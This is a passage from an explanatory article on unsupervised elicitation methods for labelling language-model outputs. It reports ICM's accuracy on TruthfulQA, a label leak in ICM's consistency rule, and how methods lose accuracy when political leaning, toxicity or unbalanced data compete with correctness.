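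Some experimental evidence supports the defenders. On the blog posts, five human annotators were right about 60% of the time, while ICM reached almost 80%, so it can't simply have reproduced their guesses. TruthfulQA is a more direct test because its questions invite common misconceptions. ICM's labels led to 90.9% accuracy there. But Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the rule against contradictions on TruthfulQA used the gold labels. It forced answers to the same question to share a label if their gold labels matched, so one obviously false answer could reveal that several others were false. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy fell only moderately without the rule, so this leak probably doesn't explain most of the result.

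However, unsupervised methods can lose accuracy when the data has a prominent feature other than correctness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the simple relabelling loop and classifiers on internal activations, but not ICM. They gave the model a correct and an incorrect solution to each maths problem, and added a character who agreed with one of them at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one solution instead usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2, presumably because these features are less prominent.

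In one test, the task was to label statements from a political fact-checking website as factually correct or incorrect. Nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The relabelling loop did better than the other methods in one respect. When the task was to label online comments as sexually explicit or not, it was the only method that didn't largely label them by how toxic they were.

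Unsupervised methods also did poorly on unbalanced data. When 99% or all of the unlabelled training examples were safe computer commands, none of these methods scored above 0.75 at ranking malicious commands above safe ones, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier trained on gold labels for an easy, unrelated task, judging whether one number is larger than another, scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with a smaller one. Gold labels on easy questions may therefore help even when nobody can label the hard ones. They did not solve the problem of prominent rivals, though, because the same classifier also followed political leaning.

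Canavan and colleagues warn that, where nobody can check the answers, such failures may go unnoticed until they do serious harm. A user can at least test whether the labels follow popular belief or the truth by collecting questions where popular belief is known to be wrong. But these questions have known answers only because somebody has already corrected the belief, often in text that the model trained on. Where everyone is still wrong, the training text may contain only the mistake.
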